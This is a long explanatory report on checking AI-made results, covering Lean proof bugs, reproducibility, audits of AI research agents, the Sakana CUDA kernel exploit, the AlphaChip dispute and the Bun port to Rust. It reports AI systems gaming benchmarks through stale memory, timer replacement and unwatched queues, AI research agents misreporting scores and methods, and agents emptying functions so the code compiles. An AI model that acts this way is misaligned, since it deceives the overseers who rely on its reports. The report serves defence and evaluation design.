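The trick used a function that cuts a piece out of a string of text. For a one-byte piece at an extremely distant position, the function's definition in Lean's logic gave the empty string, but the compiled version, which exists for speed, gave the whole string. Ilunga's file used ordinary evaluation to prove that the piece was empty, and ran the compiled code to prove that it contained the words "a truly marvelous proof". Any statement follows from that contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

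Lean allows a proof to use the result of compiled code, but it records the result as an extra axiom. The kernel correctly checked that the theorem followed from its axioms, but one of those axioms was false. The blue ticks did not show the extra axiom, but `#print axioms` listed it with the standard three, so a reader who ran that command would have known to reject the proof. Anyone who relies on a theorem proved this way must also trust the compiler and every compiled function that the proof runs.

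### When two checkers are better than one

In slides dated June 2026, the Lean project recommends running a second checker because disagreements between kernels expose bugs. This helps less if the checkers make the same mistakes.

Suppose each checker wrongly accepts one bad proof in 1,000. If their failures are independent, the second checker will also accept one in 1,000 of the bad proofs that got past the first:

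$$\frac{1}{1000} \times \frac{1}{1000} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}.$$

The second factor is the second checker's failure rate on proofs that have already passed the first. This rate could be much higher than one in 1,000, even if the second checker is as reliable overall as the first.

| Share of the first checker's failures that the second also misses | Bad proofs that pass both |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (independent) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
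| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 2,000 |
| All of them | 1 in 1,000 |

For the Collatz bug, lean4lean belongs in the last row. It is a separate program, but its author had copied the official kernel's method for inductive types, including the bug. Adding more checkers with the same copied code would not have helped.

Nanoda's bug, however, was unrelated to the kernel's. If bad proofs arrived at random, hardly any would have triggered both bugs. Kumar's file did because a person or an AI model had built it to. Multiplying the checkers' failure rates is misleading when an opponent can choose the proof. The risk then depends on whether a file with a bad proof can pass every checker, and whether the opponent can find it.

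Two days after Gopinathan's report, Lawrence Paulson questioned the value of second checkers in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026). Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that got past a kernel. He compared using a second checker to towing a spare car that also breaks down. De Moura's postmortem, published two days later, gave several counterexamples, because nanoda caught all the mistakes that Selsam had found. These came from deliberate tests, so Paulson could still say that no second checker had caught a fake in real use. But the tests show that nanoda has different weaknesses from Lean's kernel, which is what a second checker needs.

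### A kernel with a proof of its own

The Lean team's longer-term answer is a checker that comes with a proof that it works. Lean 4.35.0, released in October 2026, includes the command `lake check`, which exports a project and rechecks it in a sandbox. Adding the option `--paranoid` runs four more kernels: nanoda, lean4lean and two new ones, con-leche and con-ron (de Moura 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*).

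Claude wrote con-leche in Lean and a proof that it is consistent, under Breitner's close supervision. The proof interprets Lean's types as sets and shows that whenever con-leche accepts an object as having a certain type, the object corresponds to a member of that type's set. The set for `False` is empty, so con-leche can never accept a proof of `False`.

That argument rules out programming mistakes like the one in the Collatz case, but it assumes that the set theory behind it is free of contradiction. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Gödel proved that no consistent system capable of ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency.

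The check is also circular, because the official Lean kernel checked con-leche's proof. If that kernel still has a soundness bug, the proof could in principle be wrong. This seems a fairly small worry, because the proof would have to rely on the bug, and anyone can also check it with nanoda.

A correct program can still fail if the compiler or runtime has a bug. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking method. Con-leche depends on Lean's compiler and runtime, while con-ron depends on Rust's. A bug in one language's compiler or runtime is unlikely to exist in the other's, so there is decent reason to expect the two checkers to fail independently. However, both checkers read the same exported file and usually run on the same hardware.

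Paulson would rather make the kernel smaller. Lean's kernel has the rules for inductive types built in. Isabelle constructs such types from a few basic axioms, in code outside its kernel, so a mistake in that code can't produce a false theorem. He concedes that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, but says there have been few. Breitner's approach was partly similar. While working toward con-leche, he wrote a tool that builds any of Lean's inductive types from five basic ones. The Lean team is also simplifying the official kernel.

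In November 2026 Levent Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and people who rushed to check it used con-leche. The checker's soundness mattered far more here than it had for Fermat's Last Theorem, because the Riemann hypothesis had no earlier accepted proof.

So far, proof checking is fast enough for ordinary projects. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds using eight threads. But de Moura says the current way of running external kernels won't scale to the largest projects, one of which already exceeds 50 million lines.

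### A bet on the next fake

Some critics think people rely too much on formal verification, given that AI companies may use Lean to train their models. Max and Thomas, who wrote *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, have bet $256 on whether a convincing fake proof will appear within a year. Max wins if an AI generates a flawed Lean proof that passes comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers discuss it, and nobody discovers the flaw for at least 48 hours. The flaw can be either a bug or a subtly wrong formal statement.

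Max argues that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, regularly produces models that cheat. He sees no reason why Lean should be an exception. He also suspects that OpenAI may have found some of the bugs it reported because a model was cheating during training, though he has no evidence of this.

Thomas agrees that more bugs will appear and that AI systems will exploit them. He expects experts to notice quickly, because a fake proof has to look normal however they examine it. For instance, if someone converts the bad definition from the Collatz file back into ordinary Lean code, Lean immediately reports an error. Experts can also inspect the exported data file without running any of the attacker's code. Thomas admits that he has said little about misleading formal statements, and he worries about a small exploit hidden in an enormous project.

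His reply is convincing for a famous conjecture, because a disproof of Collatz attracts the people who know where to look. It is weaker for an obscure lemma that nobody has a reason to suspect. Xena's post on Lean checks takes a position between the two camps. In it, Buzzard says he thinks Lean code is important evidence, but only after somebody has run the tests. For many of the papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, nobody had yet run all the tests, though he had no reason to think that any would fail.

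## Open code, data and records: rerunning an AI-made analysis

Most scientific results that AI systems produce are not theorems, so a proof checker cannot verify them. When an AI system analyses hospital records or compares two algorithms, it produces numbers. An outsider who doubts the numbers can ask for the code and data and rerun the analysis.

### What a successful rerun establishes

Different sciences have used "reproduce" and "replicate" in conflicting ways. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) proposed common definitions. Reproducing a result means getting consistent numbers from the same data, code and methods. Replicating it means collecting new data to answer the same question, usually through another experiment or survey.

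An outsider who reproduces an AI-made analysis learns that the reported numbers follow from the published code and data. This rules out invented figures and copying mistakes, which are risks when a language model writes the paper, but it doesn't show that the analysis was right. Suppose three patients stayed in hospital for 4 days, 6 days and an unrecorded number of days. A script that treats the missing entry as zero gives an average stay of 3.3 days on every computer, although the two known stays average 5 days.

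Sharing the code still helps, because other people can read it and find the mistake. The National Academies mention a researcher who found errors in a widely used statistics program while trying to reproduce earlier economic results.

The rerun's numbers don't always have to match the original's to the last digit. Computers round as they calculate, so parallel processors that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different totals. The outsider has to decide how large a difference to accept, preferably before seeing the new result.

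### A perfect score from leaked data

Researchers usually test a prediction model on data kept out of its training. Data leakage happens when the training or test data contain a pattern that won't exist when the model is used on new cases, such as copies of the same case in both sets. The model's test score is then too high, and rerunning the same analysis gives the same score.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 rows, each describing one country in one year, and a civil war broke out in 10 of them. Because wars are rare, a researcher copies the war rows until there are 990 of them, matching the 990 rows of peace. The researcher then moves a random half of the rows into a test set. Each war now appears 99 times, so it almost certainly has copies in both halves. A program that memorizes the training wars and predicts "peace" for everything else will get every test row right, but it will miss every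 new war. Setting the test rows aside before making copies would have prevented this.

Kapoor and Narayanan's *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023) collected reports of leakage in 294 papers across 17 fields. One of these papers predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient was taking drugs for it. Kapoor and Narayanan consider 294 a lower bound, partly because most of the reviews they drew on had examined only the papers, not the code.

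They also examined research on predicting civil wars. Out of 124 papers, they found 12 that focused on such predictions, used separate test data and shared their complete code and data. Four of the 12 had leakage, and these were the only four that claimed complex machine-learning models beat logistic regression, a much older statistical method. One team, for example, had filled in missing values for the training and test data together. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the advantage disappeared in three papers. In the fourth, it fell from 0.14 to 0.01, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. All four papers had appeared in leading political science journals.

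An earlier version of the study, Kapoor and Narayanan's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), states that nobody could have caught these errors by reading the papers. Open code made it possible to find them, but somebody who knew about leakage had to go through it. (Kapoor and Narayanan call a finding reproducible only if the analysis is also correct, so in their terms these four papers failed to reproduce.)

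Leakage also affects systems that run their own experiments. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) reports that a correction to a well-known AI-run materials study removed a compound that had leaked from the training data.

### Rerunning the AI or rerunning what it made

Outsiders can check many AI-made results without querying the model again, so it often doesn't matter that the model can give a different answer each time. Asking GPT-5.4 Pro about Erdős problem 1196 again might produce a different proof or none, but outsiders can still check the published proof. Similarly, if an AI system writes a script to analyse a dataset, an outsider can run the script without that system.

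Rerunning the AI system itself is often impossible. A language model's output is usually partly random, and the company that owns the model may change or withdraw it. Outsiders can't keep a copy of a closed model, but they can download an open-weight model and run the same version years later. Even then, a small rounding difference can change one word, which can then change everything after it.

*AIPOCH Open-Science* (2026) describes software for recording AI-assisted research. It cites a review that distinguishes models that produce lasting artifacts from models that a published calculation still depends on. An artifact is anything released with a result that others can inspect or run, such as a script or a table.

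A calculation still depends on the model if, for instance, the model labels the data. Suppose a model reads 10,000 hospital notes, one per patient, to find patients who fell, and 100 of the patients did. If it finds all 100 but also wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,900, it reports 199 falls. If an updated model wrongly flags 2% instead, it reports 298. The estimated share of patients who fell rises from about 2% to about 3%, even though the analysis code is the same.

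The remedy is to save the labels and share them, as the National Academies recommend for the output of any step that nobody can repeat exactly. An outsider can then reproduce the figure of 199. But that figure is nearly twice the true number, and to discover this, a person has to read some of the flagged notes, about half of which will have been flagged by mistake.

Sometimes the result to be checked is the AI model. AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind model, predicts the structures that proteins form with other molecules. *Nature* published its paper in May 2024 without the code. Readers got a written outline of the algorithm and a website that limited how many predictions they could run per day and which molecules they could include, so they couldn't test the model's claimed accuracy on most potential drugs.

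Hundreds of scientists signed an open letter of protest, and DeepMind promised to release the code within six months. It released the code in November 2024 and offered academic researchers the trained model on request. By then Baidu, ByteDance and others had built similar models from the published description. Those models were useful, but testing them couldn't show how accurate DeepMind's model was.

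### What a complete package holds

To let an outsider rerun an AI-made analysis and see how it came about, a user should release:

- the code, including every helper file and the command that starts it
- the input data, or a script that generates them
- a description of the computing environment: the hardware, the operating system and the version of each piece of supporting software
- the seeds, which are starting numbers that make a random-number generator repeat the same sequence
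- the exact model version, its settings and the full prompts
- the saved output of any step that depends on a model or on chance
- the logs of all runs, including failed ones, so that outsiders can see how many attempts came before the published result

Few packages are this complete. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate some or all of the research process. Developers had released code for 83% of the systems, but had released the seeds or run records needed to reproduce a run for only 38%.

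Human researchers leave things out too, even when they know somebody will run their code. The *American Journal of Political Science* has a university reproduce each article before publication. According to the National Academies, the first attempt succeeded for only 8 of the first 116 articles, and each article takes about eight hours to reproduce.

Privacy law can also prevent a user from publishing hospital records. Someone with permission to see them may be able to rerun the analysis, but everyone else has to trust that person.

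### Linking claims to computations

Thousands of log lines are hard to use unless the reader knows which line supports which sentence in the paper. Provenance is the record of how a user produced a result, including the model, prompts, inputs, steps and versions. A good provenance record lets a reader trace a claim to the computation behind it.

*Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that reports in a draft paper that its method raised accuracy by 4.2 percentage points, although the experiment's log records less improvement. In Yin and colleagues' scheme, the claim has its own entry, which points to the exact row and value in the log. A program compares the two numbers and marks the claim "unsupported". A reviewer can then list all unsupported claims. Yin and colleagues add that giving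 a claim its own entry doesn't guarantee that it is true.

ScientistOne, a Google system that carries out research and writes papers, links each sentence that contains a number to a line of the experiment log as it drafts a paper. A program then checks that the numbers agree. The system's paper, *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026), reports that 627 of 639 numerical claims passed. Most of the 12 failures were false alarms, such as when the program treated "80GB GPU" as an experimental result. However, the program accepts differences of up to 5%, so a paper could claim 88% accuracy when the log shows 85%.

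### When the record doesn't match the run

A tidy record can still be wrong about what happened. For example, an agent may write down a plan and never carry it out, a person may check a table that the agent later changes, or a data file may be attached to the conversation even though the calculation never used it.

*AIPOCH Open-Science* describes a test session built to include some of these problems. The session contained a wrong first version of a result, a corrected version that a reviewer had checked, a later unchecked version, and a planned step that never ran. The exported record kept the review attached to the right version and did not show the planned step as completed. An ordinary folder with thorough documentation also contained the evidence needed to answer all seven questions the researchers asked about the session, so careful records seem to matter more than a special file format.

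An AI agent may write the record of its own analysis, and a language model can describe a step it skipped as fluently as one it carried out. A log that other software writes automatically as each command runs is better evidence than the agent's summary. But a user who controls the computer can edit the log, or write a new script afterwards that produces the published numbers. A rerun of that script will succeed, because it only checks whether the files produce those numbers, not how or when the files were made.

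Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two AI research systems on a pattern-recognition task. They invented the task so that the systems couldn't have seen the answers online. Neither system trained on the test data, but both sometimes created their own datasets, or used only part of the data supplied, without saying so in the papers they wrote.

Luo and colleagues then had a language model try to detect flaws in AI-generated research. Given only the paper, it was right 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. Given the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time. They recommend that journals require the logs and code for AI-generated research. That seems sensible, though a model that is wrong about a quarter of the time can't replace a careful human reviewer.

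### Google's audit of 75 AI-written papers

Meng and colleagues also audited papers by ScientistOne and four other AI research systems. Each system wrote three papers on each of five problems in computing, such as finding the cheapest way to copy data between cloud regions. All five systems used the same language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The audit consisted of four checks:

- **Scores:** Google ran the submitted code again and compared the score with the one in the paper.
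- **Rules:** Language models inspected the code for cheating and decided by majority vote. Meng and Pfister (2026), in *Science One Framework*, give the examples of exploiting the way solutions are scored and reading a file of answers.
- **References:** Software looked up every cited work in scholarly databases.
- **Methods:** Language models judged, again by majority vote, whether the paper described the algorithm in the code.

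| System | Scores that failed | Papers that broke the rules | References not found | Methods that didn't match the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sakana AI Scientist v2 | 7 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 10 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 7 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 12 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 1 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 10 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 3 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 3 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 0 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 1 of 15 |
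| All five | 18 of 60 | 11 of 75 | 66 of 1,115 | 36 of 75 |

The score check covers only four of the five problems, because the fifth problem's score depends partly on hardware speed. Sakana's system was designed for machine-learning experiments and had trouble with these tasks, so Meng and colleagues advise leaving it out of comparisons on rules and methods. Without it, 1 paper in 60 broke the rules, and 26 in 60 described a method that didn't match the code.

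Scores failed to reproduce for different reasons. In one Sakana paper, the submitted program scored 22.79, but the paper reported 25.39, which came from a different version of the program. Another Sakana program adjusted itself only when a setting was on, and scored 26.26 with the setting and 22.34 without it. Five of AutoResearchClaw's 15 programs needed helper files that were missing when Google ran them. Some of AutoResearchClaw's other scores varied by 2–3% because nobody had fixed the random seeds. Reporting a different program's score is misleading, while a missing file or seed may only mean that the package was incomplete.

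A paper can also report a nearly correct score but describe the wrong method. One AutoResearchClaw paper reported a score of 3,311, and the reruns averaged 3,214. The paper described a fast way to estimate the cost of each schedule, but the code did not include it and ran the full simulation every time. Anyone who built on the described method would be relying on something nobody had tested.

Google designed both ScientistOne and the audit in which its results look excellent. The audit missed at least one problem in ScientistOne's work. One task was to rearrange a table so that a language model could process it more efficiently. A ScientistOne program reordered the columns differently in different blocks of rows and then put the original column names back, which left values under the wrong headings. The scoring program counted rows and characters but didn't check that values had stayed in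 their columns. Only one of the five AI judges objected, so the paper passed. A DeepScientist program used the same trick, and rerunning it gave exactly the same score.

People confirmed every failure that the first three checks found, but only a sample of the judgments about methods. Meng and colleagues say the true failure rates are probably higher, because they did not systematically measure how many problems the audit missed. The reference check, for example, tests only whether a cited work exists, not whether it supports the sentence citing it.

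### Rebuilding an analysis without its code

If nobody has released the code, an outsider has to rebuild the analysis from the paper. This is harder than reproducing a result in the National Academies' sense, and it would be useful if AI agents could do it cheaply. *PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on 93 tasks, each based on a different published paper, across 12 research areas including antennas, chemistry and robotics.

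The agent receives the paper, a description of the result to reproduce and the specialist software it needs, and must submit a program that carries out the whole analysis. The evaluator then deletes all existing results, puts the submitted files in a fresh copy of the environment, cuts off the internet and runs the program. Only the files from this run count toward the score, even if the agent reports that it succeeded. Each task has a weighted list of requirements, and a submission must score more than 90% to count as a full reproduction.

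The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, fully reproduced 13 of the 93 results, though its average score was 59.08%. On 71 of the tasks, none of the ten agents fully reproduced the result. On average, the agents scored about 62% for building the models and for running them, but only 43% for showing that the output supported the paper's claim. In one task about an optical device, GPT-6 Astra got full marks for running the simulations but 41.9% for the conclusions.

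These failures are weak evidence against the papers. An expert had to build a working version of each analysis before the task was admitted, so every task was possible with the software provided. Preparing and checking the tasks took more than 1,000 hours of expert work. For now, if an agent fails to reproduce a paper, the agent has most likely made a mistake. A success is more informative, because the agent has produced the evidence again from scratch.

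The benchmark relied on a model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to grade the requirements that needed scientific judgment, much as Google's audit used language models to judge methods. The 13.98% figure is 13 divided by 93, and a different grader might have produced a number other than 13.

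## Engineering claims: tests, benchmarks and rival measurements

An outsider can confirm the score a paper reports for an AI-written program by rerunning the program. But engineers usually want to know whether the program works and whether it is better than what they already have. Unlike a theorem, a claim that an artifact works or is better is incomplete until someone specifies what the artifact must do or what it must outperform. For example, "this code is ten times faster" means little unless the reader knows which code it was compared with, on which machine and for which inputs. To check such a claim, an outsider needs the artifact, the specification and a fair comparison with the rival.

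### Fast programs that did nothing

On February 20, 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI published a report on the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that uses language models to write CUDA kernels, which are small programs that run on Nvidia's GPUs. According to *Import AI 401* (Clark, 2025), the company said that some of its kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as those in PyTorch, a standard software library for AI.

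To test a kernel, an evaluation program runs it and a reference version on the same input and compares the answers. Suppose the reference version runs first, stores the answer 3, 5, 8 in a block of memory, and then frees the block. Freeing memory doesn't erase it. If the new kernel gets the same block for its output and does nothing, the evaluation program finds 3, 5, 8 there, marks the kernel correct, and records a very short run time.

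*KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, lists this trick among the common ways to cheat on KernelBench, the set of tasks that Sakana used. An evaluator can prevent it by running the new kernel first or filling the memory with junk before each run.

Sakana's report *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) described its collection of kernels as "verified". The team also released the kernels, so anyone with a suitable GPU could run them. A reader who goes by main_horse did, and by February 24 Clark's newsletter had described the exploit.

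Sakana admitted that its system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code", as Hackster's *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* reports. The company apologized, tightened the evaluation and promised to revise its paper. It also thanked main_horse, according to a copy of the statement on the page *AI CUDA Engineer*.

*Kernel Contracts* (2026) summarizes the follow-up paper, in which Sakana's researchers describe fake speedups of 50 to 120 times. When they left out the flawed tasks, the overall speedup on 200 KernelBench tasks fell from 3.13 times to 1.49 times. A few absurd scores can distort an average. If nine kernels run 1.2 times as fast and one fake seems to run 100 times as fast, the average speedup is about 11 times.

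Some of the exploits gave correct answers by taking advantage of flawed tasks that contained redundant operations. If a task adds up a long list of numbers and then multiplies the total by zero, a kernel that just returns zero is correct and extremely fast, but useless.

### Google's disputed chip layouts

Outsiders found the problems with the Sakana kernels within four days, but a dispute over a Google method for designing chips has gone on for years.

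Chip designers must decide where to place macros, large blocks such as memories, among up to millions of smaller components. Poor placement lengthens the wires and delays the signals. In a 2021 *Nature* paper, Mirhoseini, Goldie and their colleagues at Google described a system that learns to place macros by trial and error. They said that in under six hours it produced layouts "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". Google later named it AlphaChip.

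AlphaChip places the macros one at a time. Other software then positions the smaller components and calculates a proxy cost, a quick estimate of quality based on wire length, density and congestion. AlphaChip learns to reduce this number. The measures that matter for a real chip, such as power and whether signals arrive on time, are available only after further software has finished much more of the layout.

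The paper compared AlphaChip with human experts, a placement program called RePlAce, and simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s that makes random changes and keeps those that help. Early on, annealing also accepts some changes that worsen the result, to avoid settling on a mediocre solution.

Google based its main results on designs of its own AI chips, which it did not publish. According to Communications of the ACM, the paper offered the code "upon reasonable request". Google posted code in January 2022, but supplied two functions only as compiled programs, which outsiders could run but not read.

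Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt those two functions and tried Google's code on other designs. They found that annealing and human experts did better. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, replied that this had not been a test of their method, for several reasons:

- Google had pretrained AlphaChip on 20 practice blocks, but Cheng's group started from nothing on each design. Goldie and colleagues compare this to judging AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, by a version that has never seen a game.
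- Cheng's group used 26 programs to collect experience instead of 512, and 8 GPUs instead of 16.
- They stopped training too early.
- Their test designs used older 45- and 12-nanometre technology, while Google's were below 7.

Goldie and colleagues also described a blind study from 2020, in which Google's engineers ranked anonymous layouts of 20 blocks. AlphaChip beat one commercial program 13 to 4 and another 15 to 1, with a few ties. Licence terms forbid naming the programs in public comparisons, so outsiders have only the totals Google reported to rely on.

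The objections were reasonable, and Cheng and colleagues ran new tests in response. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a journal accepted in December 2025 after peer review, starts from the pretrained model that Google released in 2024. The team used 256 programs to collect training data, doubled the length of training and added 7-nanometre designs. They kept to 8 GPUs because an earlier Google paper had recommended that setup.

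These are their results for one processor design, BlackParrot, in 45-nanometre technology. Lower is better in every column, and one GPU counts as ten processors.

| Method | Total wire (metres) | Total signal lateness (nanoseconds) | Proxy cost | Processor-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, not pretrained | 47.8 | 1,203 | 1.057 | 19,068 |
| AlphaChip, pretrained by Google | 33.2 | 1,487 | 0.970 | 21,507 |
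| Simulated annealing | 28.9 | 3,013 | 0.878 | 896 |
| RePlAce | 26.9 | 868 | 1.151 | 0.3 |
| Commercial program | 23.1 | 356 | 1.024 | 2.6 |
| Human experts | 25.9 | 322 | 1.263 | – |

Goldie and colleagues were right that pretraining matters. It shortened AlphaChip's wires here by almost a third, though they were still longer than those of all its rivals. Across nine combinations of design and technology, annealing produced shorter wires than pretrained AlphaChip in seven and a lower proxy cost in six, while pretrained AlphaChip had better timing in six. On the two larger designs, human experts beat pretrained AlphaChip on the final measures in five of six cases.

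Whether annealing beats AlphaChip depends on the measure. In the table, annealing has the best proxy cost but the worst timing, and the human experts have the reverse. Cheng and colleagues found only a weak relation between proxy cost and final quality. Its rank correlation with total lateness was 0.09, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But they looked only at layouts with fairly low proxy costs, a restriction that Goldie and colleagues had already criticized in the earlier study.

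The Register (2023) reported that *Nature* was looking into the paper. In September 2024, the journal published an addendum by the authors. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* says the addendum gives more detail about the method. Goldie and colleagues quote an editor as writing that there was "little that actually needs correcting". The editor's comment is evidence against some critics' accusations of misconduct, but it is much weaker evidence that AlphaChip beats the best alternatives, because the addendum did not give outsiders the missing designs.

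On public designs, the evidence now favours Cheng and colleagues. As of November 2025 they knew of no published reproduction of Google's claims by others, although Goldie and colleagues point to one by a different team inside Google. Outside researchers have replicated the annealing results. Outsiders can't tell who is right about Google's own chips. Google has used AlphaChip layouts in several generations of its AI chips, including 25 in Trillium, and it is unlikely to have put bad layouts in an expensive product just to defend a paper. This suggests that the layouts were good, but another method might have done better.

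### Why partial release kept the argument going

Each time outsiders tested AlphaChip, they had to substitute their own work for something Google had not released, so nobody could be sure whether a bad result came from the method or the reconstruction. Each substitution also gave its developers a reason to dismiss the result. Cheng and colleagues say they skipped pretraining in 2023 because the released code had no scripts for it, but Goldie and colleagues say the code had always supported pretraining.

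Google's critics also withheld information. According to slides from UCSD, a 2022 manuscript from inside Google, which also claimed that annealing did better, came without code or data. *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (Markov, 2024) drew on that manuscript, and Goldie and colleagues complain that Markov did not disclose that he had co-written the manuscript. They also say they asked Cheng's group more than ten times for the processed design files behind its 45-nanometre results and never got them.

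Google could settle much of this dispute without revealing secrets. Patrick Madden, a chip-design researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM, suggests that the company run the public benchmarks itself. That would at least remove the complaint that outsiders set up AlphaChip badly.

### Porting Bun with its old tests

Some engineering claims involve a specification to meet but no rival to compare against. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used AI agents to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from Zig into Rust. The new program was supposed to do what the old one did. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that up to 64 copies of Claude at a time rewrote 535,496 lines of Zig in eleven days. The rewrite added about a million lines, more than anyone could review by hand.

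Bun already had a large test suite written in TypeScript, a language that Bun runs, so the same tests worked on both versions. Willison (2026) points out that the suite could act as a conformance suite, a set of tests that any version of a program has to pass. It made 1,386,826 checks on one Linux system. The new Bun passed the whole suite on all six combinations of operating system and processor. Sumner checked by hand that the tests were really running, and reports that nobody skipped or deleted any.

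That last check was sensible because, when Sumner at one point asked the agents to get the code to compile, they replaced some troublesome functions with empty ones. Tests can catch this if they call those functions.

Even so, the port introduced 19 known bugs that the old version didn't have, all since fixed. Two of them show how a thorough test suite can miss things:

- Zig runs the code inside a certain kind of check in every build. The similar-looking Rust check disappears from the fast builds that users get, and one of these checks contained a step that Bun needed. The slower builds that developers use for debugging worked fine.
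- The agents left a temporary value of 64 where the original had 2,048. This cut the number of long file names that Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272. To notice, a test would have needed a truly enormous project, but some users have one.

The suite had also missed older problems. Sumner counts 128 bugs that the new version fixes in the last Zig version, which had presumably passed the same tests. After the port, the team began feeding automatically generated inputs to Bun's parsers, the parts that read code and data files. About 100 billion runs led to around 15 proposed fixes.

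Outsiders can check some of Sumner's other claims. Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, and wrote that Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code was already using the Rust version. Willison searched the copy of Claude Code on his own computer and found the label "Bun v1.4.0", a version not yet released. Anyone can also time the old and new versions to test the claim that the new one is 2–5% faster. But outsiders can't check the estimate that three engineers would have needed a year, because no such team did the work.

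### A theorem about every input

A test covers one input, but a proof can cover all of them. zlib is a widely used library, written in C, that compresses data. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes a version that an AI converted to Lean. It passed the test suite, and the AI also proved a theorem about it. For every sequence of bytes $d$ and every compression level $\ell$ from 0 to 255,

$$\text{if } d \text{ has fewer than } 1024^3 \text{ bytes, then} \quad \text{decompress}(\text{compress}(d, \ell)) = \text{ok}(d).$$

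Compressing any data smaller than one gigabyte (1,073,741,824 bytes) and then decompressing it gives back exactly the original. Nobody could establish this by testing, because even three bytes of data can take 16.8 million forms, and trying each form at all 256 compression levels would take 4.3 billion tests.

The theorem doesn't prove that the whole library is correct. Two functions that simply copied their input would satisfy it, so on its own it doesn't guarantee that compression makes the data smaller. The library's compress and decompress functions could also share a mistake about the file format, which could prevent other programs from reading the compressed data. The theorem doesn't cover speed, or what happens when someone decompresses a damaged or malicious file that the compress function would never produce. The project's other theorems and tests may cover some of this, but an outsider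 has to look at each one to find out.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, by kirancodes, recounts a programmer's attempt to break the Lean library. Claude ran 16 programs that fed the library unusual files, about 106 million times in all, and found no memory errors in the library's own code. It did find the bug in Lean's runtime, which is part of the trusted base, and a flaw in the part of the library that opens ZIP archives, which nobody had proved anything about. A 156-byte file with a stated size of several exabytes makes the program request that much memory and crash.

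People are still finding memory errors in the C version after decades of use. The release notes on zlib's website, *A Massively Spiffy Yet Delicately Unobtrusive Compression Library*, describe one that could write up to 8 megabytes past the end of a 32-kilobyte buffer, and Claude Opus 5.5 found another. The comparison isn't quite fair, since far more people have searched the C code for bugs, but 106 million runs without a memory error is still impressive.

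Bun would be much harder to verify by proof. The zlib theorem fits on a few lines because "you get back what you put in" is easy to state exactly. For Bun, somebody would first have to describe exactly what Bun should do for any JavaScript program, and a mistake in that description would weaken the proof. For most large programs, tests are likely to remain the main evidence for some time.

### What makes a benchmark credible to outsiders

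AI systems that write code to score well on a benchmark often find weaknesses in it, as Sakana's did. *CUDA-L1* (2025) reports that an 18-fold speedup on KernelBench was entirely fake. A GPU can work through several queues at once, but the timer measured only one, so the system's kernels ran in another.

This is common enough for benchmark designers to count the cases. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) rejected 589 kernels from AI agents, or 14.5% of all submissions. These were the most frequent tricks:

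| Trick | Kernels |
|---|---|
| Calculating with less precise numbers than the task requires | 259 |
| Replacing the function that measures time | 134 |
| Doing the work in a queue that the timer doesn't watch | 100 |
| Saving the right answer during the accuracy check and replaying it during timing | 67 |

Hidden test cases make some cheating harder, because a kernel that has stored the answers to known inputs will fail on new ones. *Kernel Contracts* argues that Sakana's original evaluation went wrong because it did not test the kernels on input sizes held back from the system. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* uses a similar design to measure cheating. The agents improve their code on some tasks, and the researchers evaluate it on others that the agents can't see.

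The number of hidden cases matters too. If a kernel fails on one input in ten, five random cases will miss the fault 59% of the time, but fifty will miss it only 0.5% of the time. If it fails on one input in a million, even thousands of cases will probably miss it. Outsiders also have to trust whoever keeps the cases secret. Organizers can reduce the need for that trust by publishing the cases afterwards, or by generating new random inputs for every run.

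It also helps if somebody other than the user does the measuring, as in blind prediction contests. *CANN Bench* (2026) gives credit for speed only if the evaluator can confirm the output and show that the submitted kernel produced it. This rules out the shortcut described in *Kevin* (2025), where a model copies the reference code instead of writing a kernel. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) puts each kernel inside the software that runs a whole language model, and measures how quickly and accurately the language model answers. Hiding work in another queue doesn't help, because the language model either waits for the result or gives a wrong answer.

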